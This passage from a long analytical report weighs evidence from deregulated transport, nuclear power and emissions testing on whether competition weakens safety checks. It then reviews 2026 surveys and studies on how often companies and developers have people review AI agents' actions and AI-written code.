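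Moses and Savage are more concerned, because other factors that affect safety got worse. Airlines hired so many pilots that average experience fell considerably, especially at commuter airlines. A survey by the pilots' union reported more postponed repairs and pressure on some captains to accept aircraft with systems that didn't work. The union had an interest in complaining, and the newest jets needed less maintenance. But accidents are rare enough that an airline can be careless for years before its safety record gets worse. A company that has stopped reviewing its AI's work could also look safe for a while.

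The average also obscures a decline in safety for some passengers. The big airlines stopped flying to many small towns, and commuter airlines took over with smaller aircraft. Using Oster and Zorn's figures, Rose calculates a risk of about 0.87 deaths per million passenger trips on the larger commuter airlines, compared with 0.60 on the jets they replaced. But the commuter airlines flew more than twice as often, and some of their passengers would otherwise have driven, at a risk of around two deaths per million trips.

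The record of new jet airlines is harder to judge. In 1979–86, a passenger on one of them had about a 1 in 870,000 chance of dying per flight, more than eight times the average for all American jet airlines, but that figure is based on three fatal accidents. Savage reports other research that found no clear difference in safety between established airlines and those that entered in the early 1980s. The next wave of new airlines, which included ValuJet, did worse. ValuJet grew quickly and closed in 1996 after a crash near Miami exposed serious maintenance problems.

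### Profit margins and accidents

Better evidence for the first view comes from comparing airlines by profitability. Rose (1990) used records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to compare each airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) with its accidents in the following year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

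The result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, but it gets stronger when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. This comparison makes it unlikely that the link exists only because good managers are good at both profits and safety, since the same airline had more accidents after its less profitable years.

The link between profits and safety seems to be concentrated in smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect of profits on accidents at the largest airlines, though the accident data are too sparse to establish that size makes a difference. The difference is clearer in reports of lesser incidents from 1981–86. At the smallest airlines in the study, an extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while the largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Because airlines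 report these incidents themselves, the true link at small airlines could be stronger than the measured one, since struggling airlines might hide some incidents and so look safer than they are.

Later studies mostly agree. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* describes a study by Raghavan and Rhoades of American airlines from 1980 to 2002, with results very similar to Rose's. A Canadian study by Dionne and colleagues had mixed results. Among smaller airlines, those with higher margins had more accidents, the opposite of Rose's result. But smaller airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, and airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety records than solvent ones. That last finding fits the argument that owners with nothing left to lose take less care.

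Thin margins could have caused accidents without deregulation raising the accident rate, because the effect may be small compared with everything else that was making flying safer. In one version of Rose's model, accident rates fell by about 7% a year for reasons unrelated to any single airline. If competition had cut every airline's margin by five percentage points, her main estimate implies about 5% more accidents, which would have cancelled roughly eight months of that progress. That change would be too small to notice on a chart of accident rates. The first view could therefore be right about the direction of the effect in aviation but wrong about how much it matters.

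### What a crash costs an airline

The second view depends on customers punishing unsafe airlines, which they do only weakly. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that crashes had little or no effect on demand before deregulation and only a weak one afterwards. Insurance covered most of the direct costs, so the main remaining penalty was lost customers. According to Moses and Savage, Borenstein and Zimmerman put the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average jet airline, and the average loss in the airline's stock market value at $4.5 million. Lost revenue isn't all lost profit, since an airline can fly less while demand is down. Even if a life were worth just $1 million, a crash that killed 100 people would cost society more than 20 times what it cost shareholders.

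Passengers also forget crashes quickly. Less than a year after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago, *After the Crash* found no detectable sign that travellers were choosing other kinds of aircraft. Investors do distinguish between crashes by cause. Research described in the magazine Regulation (1987) found that an airline's shares fell by an average of 2.4% after a crash caused by pilot error, but didn't react to crashes with other causes.

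Some of the penalty for a crash falls on rivals. Savage cites research from Taiwan that found an airline lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months after a crash, while demand for other airlines dropped temporarily by 5%. In a market of five equal airlines, the four that hadn't crashed would together lose almost as much in a month as the one that had. Shared losses like this could make competing companies less careful than a monopolist.

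Savage asks why airlines almost never compete on safety, when theory suggests that some should offer extra safety at a higher fare. His main answer is that passengers couldn't tell which airlines were safer. They may recognise a notoriously bad airline, but crashes are too rare for them to rank ordinary airlines or to identify and reward an unusually good one. An airline that advertised its safety would also remind people that planes crash.

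In Savage's model, which works much like the decision rule for human review, an airline would still spend something on safety even if that won it no customers, because a crash would destroy its aircraft, bring legal claims and reduce bookings. Airlines also face federal safety rules and inspectors. The threat of these losses and federal oversight probably explain more of the industry's safety record than passengers' choices do.

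### Railways and trucking

Railway safety was declining before deregulation and improved after it. Until 1980 the federal government controlled most freight rates and made railways keep running lines that lost money. Several railways went bankrupt, and many stopped maintaining their track properly, so more trains derailed on broken rails. The Staggers Act of 1980 let railways negotiate prices and made it easier for them to drop unprofitable lines. Savage reports that by the early 2000s the rate of collisions and derailments was a quarter of its 1978 peak.

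In *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, Ellig and McLaughlin attribute about 89% of the fall in railroad accident rates from 1978 to 2013 to deregulation under the Staggers Act. They separated the Act's effect from that of safety rules by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in federal regulations. Safety rules had quadrupled since 1975, but in their analysis most of the rules' benefit came before 1980. They conclude that deregulation restored the railroads' own incentive to avoid accidents.

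The 89% is more exact than the evidence allows. A count of words in the rulebook doesn't measure how often anyone enforced the rules, and Savage shows that government inspections of track rose sharply after 1978, just as accidents began to fall. Railways' spending on track also rose, so closely in step with inspections until the mid-1990s that he thinks statistics can hardly separate their effects. The railways said they spent more because they were financially healthier. Safety officials said the railways could finally afford the work inspectors had been telling them to do. Railways also did much less shunting of individual wagons, which is dangerous work.

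The railways are also a doubtful example of growing competition. They could now compete with lorries on price, but mergers reduced the number of major railways from more than 40 in 1980 to seven by 2003. The biggest change was that they had money again. This supports Rose's finding that companies with healthier finances have fewer accidents, but it is weak evidence about whether more rivals make a company careful.

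Trucking is a better example of the competition people feared. After 1980, many small firms entered, often with worse-than-average safety records, and price cutting forced many middle-sized firms out. Yet the number of fatal crashes involving large trucks stayed fairly constant while the distance they drove doubled. Better cars, seat belts and less drink-driving made the roads safer for everyone, but the fatal crash rate for trucks fell faster than the rate for all vehicles.

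The government responded to the new entrants to trucking with a national licence for commercial drivers, tighter vehicle standards, safety audits of firms and more roadside inspections. Savage concludes that stronger oversight can prevent a decline in safety even when deregulation creates dangers. He has no comparison group of truckers who faced the new competition without the new inspections, so the number of crashes the inspections prevented is unknown. But trucking is the clearest case in this section of competition bringing in weaker companies and the government tightening oversight in response.

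A company might protect its customers while working its staff harder, so employee injuries matter as well as crashes. In *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, Savage (2004) compared transportation injuries that kept workers from their jobs or normal duties with those in manufacturing from 1973 to 2001. Railway injuries rose until about 1980 and then fell steeply. He detected no effect of deregulation in trucking or aviation. Injuries relative to the amount of work done seemed to worsen in both compared with manufacturing, but the change was not statistically significant. Savage had only a few years of data from before deregulation, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

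### Nuclear reactors

When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at those reactors with changes at the rest over the same years. If safety improved more at the reactors that were sold, the sale is probably the reason. This comparison is stronger evidence than a before-and-after trend, because better technology or stricter national rules should affect both groups.

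Safety improved at the reactors that were sold. In a summary of her research, Hausman reports fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also produced considerably more electricity, which might have put more strain on them.

Hausman's explanation is that an idle reactor is expensive for a company that sells at market prices. Suppose a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and earns $20 per megawatt-hour after running costs. Its owner loses $480,000 for each day it is shut down. A utility whose regulator let it recover its costs through customers' bills had less to lose from a shutdown. The new owners therefore had a stronger reason to prevent the malfunctions that stop a reactor, apart from any concern for people living nearby.

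Lei and Tsai (2019) rechecked the result for emergency shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only earlier years. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. They disagree about whether the sales made reactors safer, but neither side found that the sales made reactors more dangerous, which is still a problem for the simplest form of the first view.

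The evidence covers small failures, but people mainly fear a catastrophe. Hausman assumes the two are correlated. She also warns that the profit motive alone isn't enough to ensure safety, because the law limits owners' liability and they don't bear the full cost of a disaster. Her explanation depends on a regulator with the power to shut an unsafe plant, since otherwise the owner might keep running it. A plant that will soon close for good also has fewer future profits to protect, so its owner may skip repairs.

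### Vehicle emissions tests

Competition had a different effect on garages that test cars for pollution. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed sites in New York State from 2007 to 2010. Most drivers wanted their cars to pass, and garages couldn't compete on price because the state fixed the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

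Bennett and colleagues counted each site's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each additional rival raised the chance that a car would pass by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase amounts to about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. One more rival for every site would have meant roughly 20,000 extra passes over the four years. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect.

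Dense neighbourhoods differ from empty ones in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that only competition would explain.

| Comparison | Effect of more rivals on passes |
|---|---|
| Sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles | None |
| Sites open to the public | Increase |
| Cars from before 2001, easier to pass by cheating | Large increase |
| Newer cars, harder to pass by cheating | Almost none |
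| Sites in their first year | At least three times the increase at older sites |
| Luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages | Almost none |

Together, these findings are strong evidence that garages cheated to keep customers. They probably erased the fault codes stored in a car's computer just before the test, which also reset the car's self-checks. This worked better on older cars because the rules let them pass with more self-checks incomplete.

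A garage that failed a car could lose much more than the test fee. A car such as a 2006 Jeep needed about $2,200 of servicing and repairs a year, and garages typically kept half of that as gross profit. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. The state audited every site at least once in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109, but a garage that expected to lose customers to a nearby competitor might still risk its licence by passing a car that should have failed.

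Sites with no rival nearby were also more likely to be among the strictest tenth in the state (10.9%, compared with 9.1% of other sites). This is close to what the first view predicts for human review, that competition makes the most careful companies less careful. But competition may explain only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite research on older kinds of emissions test, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. The effect of each extra rival, one in a hundred, is modest by comparison. Even garages with no rival on the same block had reason to please drivers, who could go to one further away.

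This also happens outside garages. Bennett and colleagues cite research finding that American liver-transplant centres with more competitors exaggerated how ill their patients were, to move them up the waiting list. Another study found that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Companies pay for the ratings of their own bonds, so they prefer a generous agency.

### Why the results differ

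In all of these industries, competition pushed companies towards what their paying customers wanted. Airline passengers want to survive the flight, even if they can't judge an airline's safety well. Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, and hardly notice the pollution from one exhaust. Reputation can keep a seller honest with its customers, but it can also encourage the seller to cheat everyone else, because a garage known for being lenient gets more business. The views that open this dispute are therefore closer than they look, since both rely on customers switching and they differ only on whether those customers want more checking or less.

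Companies under competitive pressure are more likely to maintain safety if their errors also hurt them and if somebody is monitoring them. Who gets hurt can't be the only factor, since people outside the company suffer most from both truck crashes and nuclear disasters.

| Industry | Mainly at risk | What buyers can see | Does an accident stop the business? | Safety inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
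| Airlines | Passengers and crew | Notorious airlines only | It destroys or grounds aircraft, and some customers stay away for a while | Strong |
| Freight railways | Workers, people near the track, cargo | Delays and damaged goods | It can block a line | Grew from the 1970s |
| Trucking | Mostly people in other vehicles | Late or damaged goods | Usually only one truck | Grew after deregulation |
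| Nuclear power | Workers, and neighbours in a disaster | Very little | Yes, sometimes for a long time | Strong, with power to close a plant |
| Emissions tests | Anyone who breathes the air | Whether the car passed | No, unless the state finds out | Audits at least yearly, few sites lost their licences |

Margins matter too, but they vary as much within an industry as between industries. The smaller airlines in Rose's study seem to have been more sensitive to a bad year than the largest ones. Reactors had comfortable operating profits because their fuel cost so much less than the coal or gas of rival plants, so their owners had profits to protect. Garages in their first year had very little to protect. About 40% of new testing sites stopped testing within a year, and new sites responded most strongly to nearby rivals.

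Regulators change the result partly by making hidden errors expensive. Without inspectors, a reactor with a worn safety system might run at full profit until something went badly wrong. If an inspector can shut it down, the owner could lose money as soon as next week. But having a regulator isn't enough. The emissions sites had inspectors too, and an auditor who visits once or twice a year will probably not see a mechanic erase a fault code.

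Several explanations would fit these five industries equally well, because there are about as many conditions as industries and nobody has varied the conditions one at a time. The most reliable comparison is within the emissions study. Every garage was in the same state, under the same law, and used the same test, but competition made a difference only where customers could switch garages and cheating was easy.

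### Which conditions uses of AI share

A software company that puts AI-written code into a live product is in a similar position to the owner of a reactor. A bad change can take the service offline, which the company notices at once and which loses it money every hour. More competition could well make the company check more, because customers who can't log in can switch to a competitor. The comparison doesn't hold for a change that quietly exposes customers' data, because the service keeps running and earning money.

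A retailer's chatbot is closer to an airline, because its mistakes mostly harm paying customers. It lacks one of the main protections airlines have, since there is no equivalent of aviation inspectors. But chatbots make mistakes far more often than planes crash, and most of the mistakes are minor. A retailer with 50,000 conversations a month can therefore measure its chatbot's error rate in a way no airline can measure its crash risk, and customers have more chances to notice a bad chatbot.

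Claims handling, tenant screening and sorting job applicants are more like emissions tests, because the people harmed by a wrong decision aren't the ones who buy the service. If insurers gave more work to contractors with lower payouts, competition could produce wrongful refusals even if no insurer wanted them. A contractor whose reviewers overturned many refusals would lose business, like the strict garage. The closest parallel would be a firm that employers pay to certify that their hiring software is fair, because employers could switch to another certifier if it failed too many of them.

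Some of these businesses will also have thin margins, and a start-up that sells AI claims handling may resemble a garage in its first year. The airline evidence suggests that a large, profitable insurer would be less likely to cut human review after one bad year. This is a guess based on a different industry, where even the difference in accidents between large and small airlines was hard to establish.

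The biggest weakness of this comparison is that AI errors can be harder to observe. Airlines can hardly conceal a crash, and the government has counted crashes for decades, so economists could study whether competition affected safety. Nobody keeps a similar count of loans that a bank's AI wrongly refused. If competition reduced human review across lending and harmed thousands of applicants, the harm might not show up in any statistic. The reassuring safety records of airlines and reactors come from industries whose errors were counted, and a company that knows its errors will be counted has more reason to prevent them.

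Better technology could also hide an effect of competition on safety. Aviation got safer so quickly that a modest harm from competition would not have shown in the overall trend. If AI systems keep getting more accurate, total errors may fall even while companies review too little, so fewer errors would be poor evidence that they review enough. Comparing companies with more and fewer rivals in the same year, as Bennett and colleagues did with garages, avoids this problem.

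A cheaper service can also replace something worse. Savage cites estimates that airline deregulation prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year between 1978 and 1988 because more people flew instead of driving, but that moving freight from rail to road caused 30 to 230 extra deaths a year. He notes that these effects are far larger than the changes in safety within each industry. An unreviewed AI service that helps tenants write to their landlords might make more mistakes than a solicitor would, but many of its users would never have hired a solicitor and would often have sent nothing. By contrast, an employer that replaces a careful recruiter with unreviewed software gives applicants a worse version of a service they already had.

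Human review is a kind of inspection, so the closest evidence is about companies that inspect things. When competition grew, airlines sent their engines to the workshop less often, and the engines ran as reliably as before. Garages with more rivals passed more cars that polluted too much. An airline loses money when an engine fails, while a garage loses nothing when a car it has passed pollutes the air. A bank that uses AI to spot fraud against itself also loses money when the AI misses something, so it could probably cut some review safely under pressure from rivals. A bank that uses AI to freeze customers' accounts is closer to the garage, at least for the customers it doesn't mind losing.

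## What surveys show about human review in companies that use AI

Nobody has complete data on how often companies check their AI's work, so much of the evidence comes from asking managers. By contrast, researchers could tell that competition made New York garages more lenient on emissions tests because New York has data on every test. People who cite managers' answers often confuse three questions: whether companies are cutting human review, whether they feel pressure from competitors, and whether the pressure causes the cuts. There is a fair amount of evidence on the first, mostly from software, but little on the second and almost none on the third.

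### Plans to let agents act without approval

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed groups of its readers and panel members in June, July and August 2026. It asked whether their companies let AI agents make some changes to live systems without a person's approval once automated tests pass. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of August respondents whose companies use autonomous agents either allowed this or were building systems to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

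This looks like a retreat from automation, but it was mostly a change of plans. In August, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes by certain low-risk agents, and another 24% were building towards it. The June shares were 34% and 33%, according to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). So the share of companies that had actually dropped the reviewer hardly moved over the summer. (If June's figures include companies without agents, the August equivalents are 27% and 20%. A fall from 34% to 27% could still be chance in samples this small.)

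In August, 140 people answered, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents, so the 56% is roughly 66 people. A random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but these respondents chose to take part. Different people also answered each month. The overall figure rose from 66% in June to 75% in July, then fell to 56% in August. Companies rarely change how they release software that quickly, so some of the swing probably comes from who happened to answer. The share of respondents with the final say on buying AI rose from 44% in July to 53% in August, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the figure for these buyers fell even further, from 88% to 61%.

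Respondents had good reason to be wary of automated tests. In June, 50% of those whose companies test AI before release said that, within the past year, an agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. Only 5% fully trusted automated tests, and only about a quarter of companies ran real-time quality checks on live output. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share with full trust in the tests nearly tripled in July, mainly among companies that hadn't yet had such a failure, while the share reporting a failure stayed at just under half. In August, the share reporting a failure was 61%.

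The July survey also found that companies whose tested agents had failed with customers were the most likely to remove people from the process. These companies may not have learned caution from the failures. But companies that automate more will also have more failures, so the result may just show which companies use agents most.

Companies that want to keep human approval may not be planning to spend more on it. Between VentureBeat's July and August surveys, the share of respondents expecting to keep approval doubled, but the share who chose human review as the kind of reliability spending that would grow most over the next year barely changed, from 31% to 30%. A company can keep its approval step without adding reviewers, even if its agents send those reviewers twice as many changes.

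VentureBeat's question covers only changes to software and systems, which are a small part of what companies do with AI. It leaves out decisions about claims, loans and job applicants. A company that lets an agent correct typos on its help pages also gives the same answer as one that lets agents release a tenth of its code.

### Rules, trust and readiness

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 and asked whether their companies had decided how and when a person needs to check a model's output. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that the 92 respondents who reported the largest gains from AI were more likely to say yes than the 1,429 others whose companies use it. Such a rule can reduce review as easily as increase it, because it also settles when nobody has to check. The answers therefore show whether a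 company has thought about review but not how much of it the company does.

McKinsey's results on jobs give a reason for caution about companies' stated plans for AI. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% said it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. If managers similarly overestimate how soon they will cut human review, many of the companies that told VentureBeat they were building towards unreviewed changes won't reach that point within a year.

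Among companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilot projects rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller companies it stayed at 22%. If a company's agents do more work and its review team stays the same size, people will check a smaller share of that work, even if the company hasn't decided to cut review.

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveys leaders of billion-dollar American companies about AI every quarter. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) reports that 60% restrict agents from accessing sensitive data without human oversight, and nearly half keep a person in the loop across high-risk work. Only 26% of the companies surveyed had deployed agents, so many of those that didn't report keeping a person in the loop may have had no agents to review, rather than agents working unchecked.

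KPMG itself doubts the 26% figure, which was 42% a quarter earlier. It thinks leaders are now stricter about what they call an agent. Other answers also changed sharply, with the share of leaders who said their board members had substantial AI expertise rising from 8% to 40% in two quarters. KPMG also gives its sample as 130 people, but one of its tables shows 305 answers to a question that allowed only one answer per person.

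In KPMG's 2026 survey of 400 chief executives, 53% planned AI-related job cuts in some areas and 89% expected to employ more people overall. Those answers can both be true. When asked about the workforce figures in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026), KPMG's US chief executive said, "You've got to discount the percentages," though he agreed with their direction.

In an older survey, which Harvard Business Review Analytic Services carried out in July 2025, only 6% of 603 business and technology leaders fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes on their own (Lichtenberg, 2025, in *HBR*). Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work. These results are consistent with VentureBeat's finding that about a third of companies let some agents make unreviewed changes, because a manager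 can let an agent update a test server without trusting it to run payroll. Agents have improved a great deal since July 2025, so the 6% is probably out of date.

The same survey found that only 12% of leaders thought their controls on risk were fully in place. Only 9% of the organisations had fully deployed agents, and half were still piloting or exploring them, so the other 88% did not all deploy agents before they were ready. Weak controls matter much less in a pilot that doesn't affect customers.

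*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey which found that 62% of IT professionals use AI agents to diagnose outages and 56% can't measure the quality of the agents' output. If both figures cover the same people, at least 18% use agents to diagnose outages but can't measure the quality of their output. A company that can't measure how often its AI is wrong can't work out how much review is worth paying for, so it may be reviewing too little or too much.

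### How sponsors and wording affect the results

The companies that pay for these surveys often sell something related to the answers. Workato, which makes software for automating business processes, sponsored the Harvard survey with Amazon Web Services. In that survey, 86% of leaders expected investment in agents to rise, and few had the systems to support them. Both results would help a company that sells such systems. A sponsor can choose topics where honest answers are likely to help sales, without falsifying anything. KPMG advises companies on AI, and VentureBeat used its June survey to promote the theme of its conference.

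Survey sponsors have different interests. A company that sells agents benefits if customers think their competitors have already automated, while one that sells oversight tools benefits if customers think their competitors automated recklessly. Readers therefore can't correct for sponsorship by assuming that surveys always understate, or always overstate, the amount of human review.

Small changes in a survey's wording can affect its results more than who sponsors it. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), the US Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025. It had asked whether businesses used AI in "the production of goods and services", and 10% of respondents said yes in the last survey before the change. It now asks about AI in "any business function", so a firm that uses AI only in marketing or accounts can also say yes, and the figures from before and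 after aren't directly comparable. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Hoffreumon and colleagues, 2026) lists American surveys whose results range from under 6% of firms using AI in 2018 to over 50% having invested in it by 2025–26. The later survey asked executives whether their firms had invested in AI, which is easier to say yes to than whether they use it.

Questions about oversight are even vaguer. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be "generally autonomous", with humans acting as oversight, within four years. One respondent might imagine an employee approving every payment, and another an employee checking a dashboard once a week. In a separate survey of more than 9,000 leaders, Deloitte found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions, and it warns that this use may be growing faster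 than oversight. But a person still makes the final decision in these cases, and the 60% figure doesn't measure whether executives check what the AI tells them.

Managers may also describe the policy rather than what happens. The British employers mentioned earlier believed that people made their hiring decisions, but in practice the software made them. A survey of managers would have recorded those employers as having human review. Records of what people approve are therefore better evidence than opinions, and software development has the most such records.

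### What people approve when an agent asks

Anthropic's records of its coding agent, Claude Code, show that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%, according to *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article about the company's research. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. It also found that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

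Some users switch off approvals for reasons other than carelessness. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action by default, so some users were just adjusting it to their preferences once they knew the tool. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on automation from the start. Users who switch off approvals can still review the work afterward. At Adobe, for example, engineers let the agent work without approvals and then review the finished changes.

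These records will soon become harder to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic started making an automated check, rather than human approval, the default for individual and team subscribers. The check remained optional for large companies at first, but Anthropic planned to make it their default too. The share of actions that a person approves will now fall even at companies that never discussed cutting review, and researchers could easily mistake the fall for a deliberate decision. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, although in its tests the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

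Even when a person is present, they direct the AI much more than they check its work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 agentic coding sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions by the agent. The study excludes sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial share of activity, so people are probably less involved across all sessions than these figures suggest.

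*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about approving AI agents' actions and reviewing the code agents write. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 36% for letting the agent use the internet or other connected tools, and 21% for letting it read passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so for at least one type of action, only slightly below the 67% among the others. A company whose engineers review code carefully therefore can't assume that they also read the agent's requests carefully.

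The survey also shows the gap between policy and practice within a single group. Of these developers, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 64% often approved something without close review, so at least 27% did both. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would struggle to find out later what they had approved.

Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This resembles VentureBeat's finding about companies whose agents had failed. The link remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved more without close review than other developers, for six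 of the seven types of action. They may have other safeguards that make this reasonable, though Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom used more safeguards.

The developers were volunteers rather than a representative sample, and about a third were freelancers. But Wu and colleagues screened the answers unusually carefully. They discarded 251 of the 583 submissions because people had finished too fast to have read the questions properly. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that someone had used an AI to fill in the form. A quick online poll of managers could easily contain many such answers.

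### How much AI-written code nobody reviews

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, anyone can see whether a person commented on a proposed change before the project accepted it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By February 2026 this share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for code written by people, which was about 14%.

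This is the opposite of what we would expect if review always declined over time. But the earlier study of 400 reviewers found that they approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents' code. Both findings can be true, since projects may be reviewing more of the changes while each reviewer checks them less carefully. Projects also seem to choose fairly sensibly which changes to skip. Over the whole period, projects that merged some changes unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

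Whether agents' code gets less scrutiny than people's code depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the shares across projects, giving small projects as much weight as large ones, and included the early months when review was rare.

| Who reviewed the merged change | Code by agents | Code by people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
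| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes had at least one independent reviewer, compared with 48.0% of people's changes. If the agent counts only as a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the share for agents' changes drops to 25.4%. The second way of counting is usually more cautious for a company, because the person who ran the agent wants the task finished and may have misunderstood it in the same way the agent did.

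Human review looks much rarer in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which found no recorded review for 61.4% of the changes AI agents proposed to popular projects. A further 22.7% had been reviewed only by AI agents, which leaves about 16% with a recorded human review. But the study includes all proposed changes, not just merged ones, and a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. Software records can therefore understate how much review happens, while managers' answers tend to overstate it.

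When people do review agents' code, they often change it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 45.1% of merged changes from agents needed revisions from reviewers, most often to fix bugs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. These findings are evidence against the idea that most code review is nominal. However, all these studies used public projects, and a company's private code could get more or less attention.

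### Whether companies feel pressure from competitors

Managers describe competitive pressure to use AI. In interviews for *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), people talked about the stress of seeing competitors announce AI projects when their own company didn't even have a prototype, and then having to explain themselves to others. One interviewee imitated the question as "Hey, we've seen competitor X doing this". Another complained that companies were being pushed into AI instead of looking for good uses for it.

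Interviews like these show that the pressure exists but not how common it is. They also describe pressure to adopt AI, which a company could satisfy by launching a chatbot and having staff approve every answer. That pressure leads companies to cut review only if reviewers delay the launch or make the service too expensive.

Spending plans are indirect evidence of pressure. In KPMG's quarterly survey, 67% of leaders said they would maintain their AI spending through a recession, while 59% expected a measurable return within a year. So at least 8% would maintain their spending without expecting a measurable return that soon. Some of them may fear falling behind, but others may be willing to wait longer for a return.

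Individual developers also feel competitive pressure. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, those who found agents more demanding to supervise, or had more trouble with them, tended to report more pressure to keep up with other people. This is rivalry between workers rather than companies, so it could exist even in a monopoly. A developer who reads every request from an agent may look slow to their manager if a colleague approves everything.

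VentureBeat's June survey comes closest to showing that companies are cutting human review before their controls are ready. Two-thirds allowed changes without human review or were working towards it, although only 5% fully trusted the tests that would replace the reviewer. Competition is one possible reason, but a company might also accept imperfect tests because the changes are minor and easy to undo, or because its reviewers weren't catching much.

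### Whether the pressure reduces review

Research on competition and AI mostly concerns adoption. *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026) argues that companies under acute pressure don't have time for every stage of preparation, so they go more directly from having the resources to trying out AI. If so, competition could speed up adoption and leave less time to plan review. But the paper's prediction is about experiments and prototypes, and a company that skips a planning stage can still check the results.

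Firms' capabilities, as well as competition, influence whether they adopt AI. Hoffreumon and colleagues cite a Canadian study that found firms with complementary capabilities were more likely to adopt AI, and a French one that found data security systems and staff training in technology predicted first-time adoption. Those firms may also be better prepared to oversee AI. If so, the earliest adopters in a market could be among the more careful, and a simple comparison of adopters with other firms would miss any harm that competition did to human review.

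Companies have something to gain from fewer approvals. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of the automated check submit about 25% more code changes than other users. If the check caused the whole difference, a software company that kept asking people for approval would need about five developers to match four at a rival that used it. But the developers who chose the check may already have been more productive, and Anthropic is promoting the feature. More submitted changes also mean more code to review later.

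The timing of the survey results gives little support to the idea that competition simply drives companies to cut human review. Between July and August 2026, the share of VentureBeat's respondents expecting to keep human approval doubled, and competition between their companies is unlikely to have eased that much in a month. Unreviewed merges on GitHub became rarer while the use of coding agents spread. Competition may still have kept review lower than it would otherwise have been, but some other factor was strong enough to increase it.

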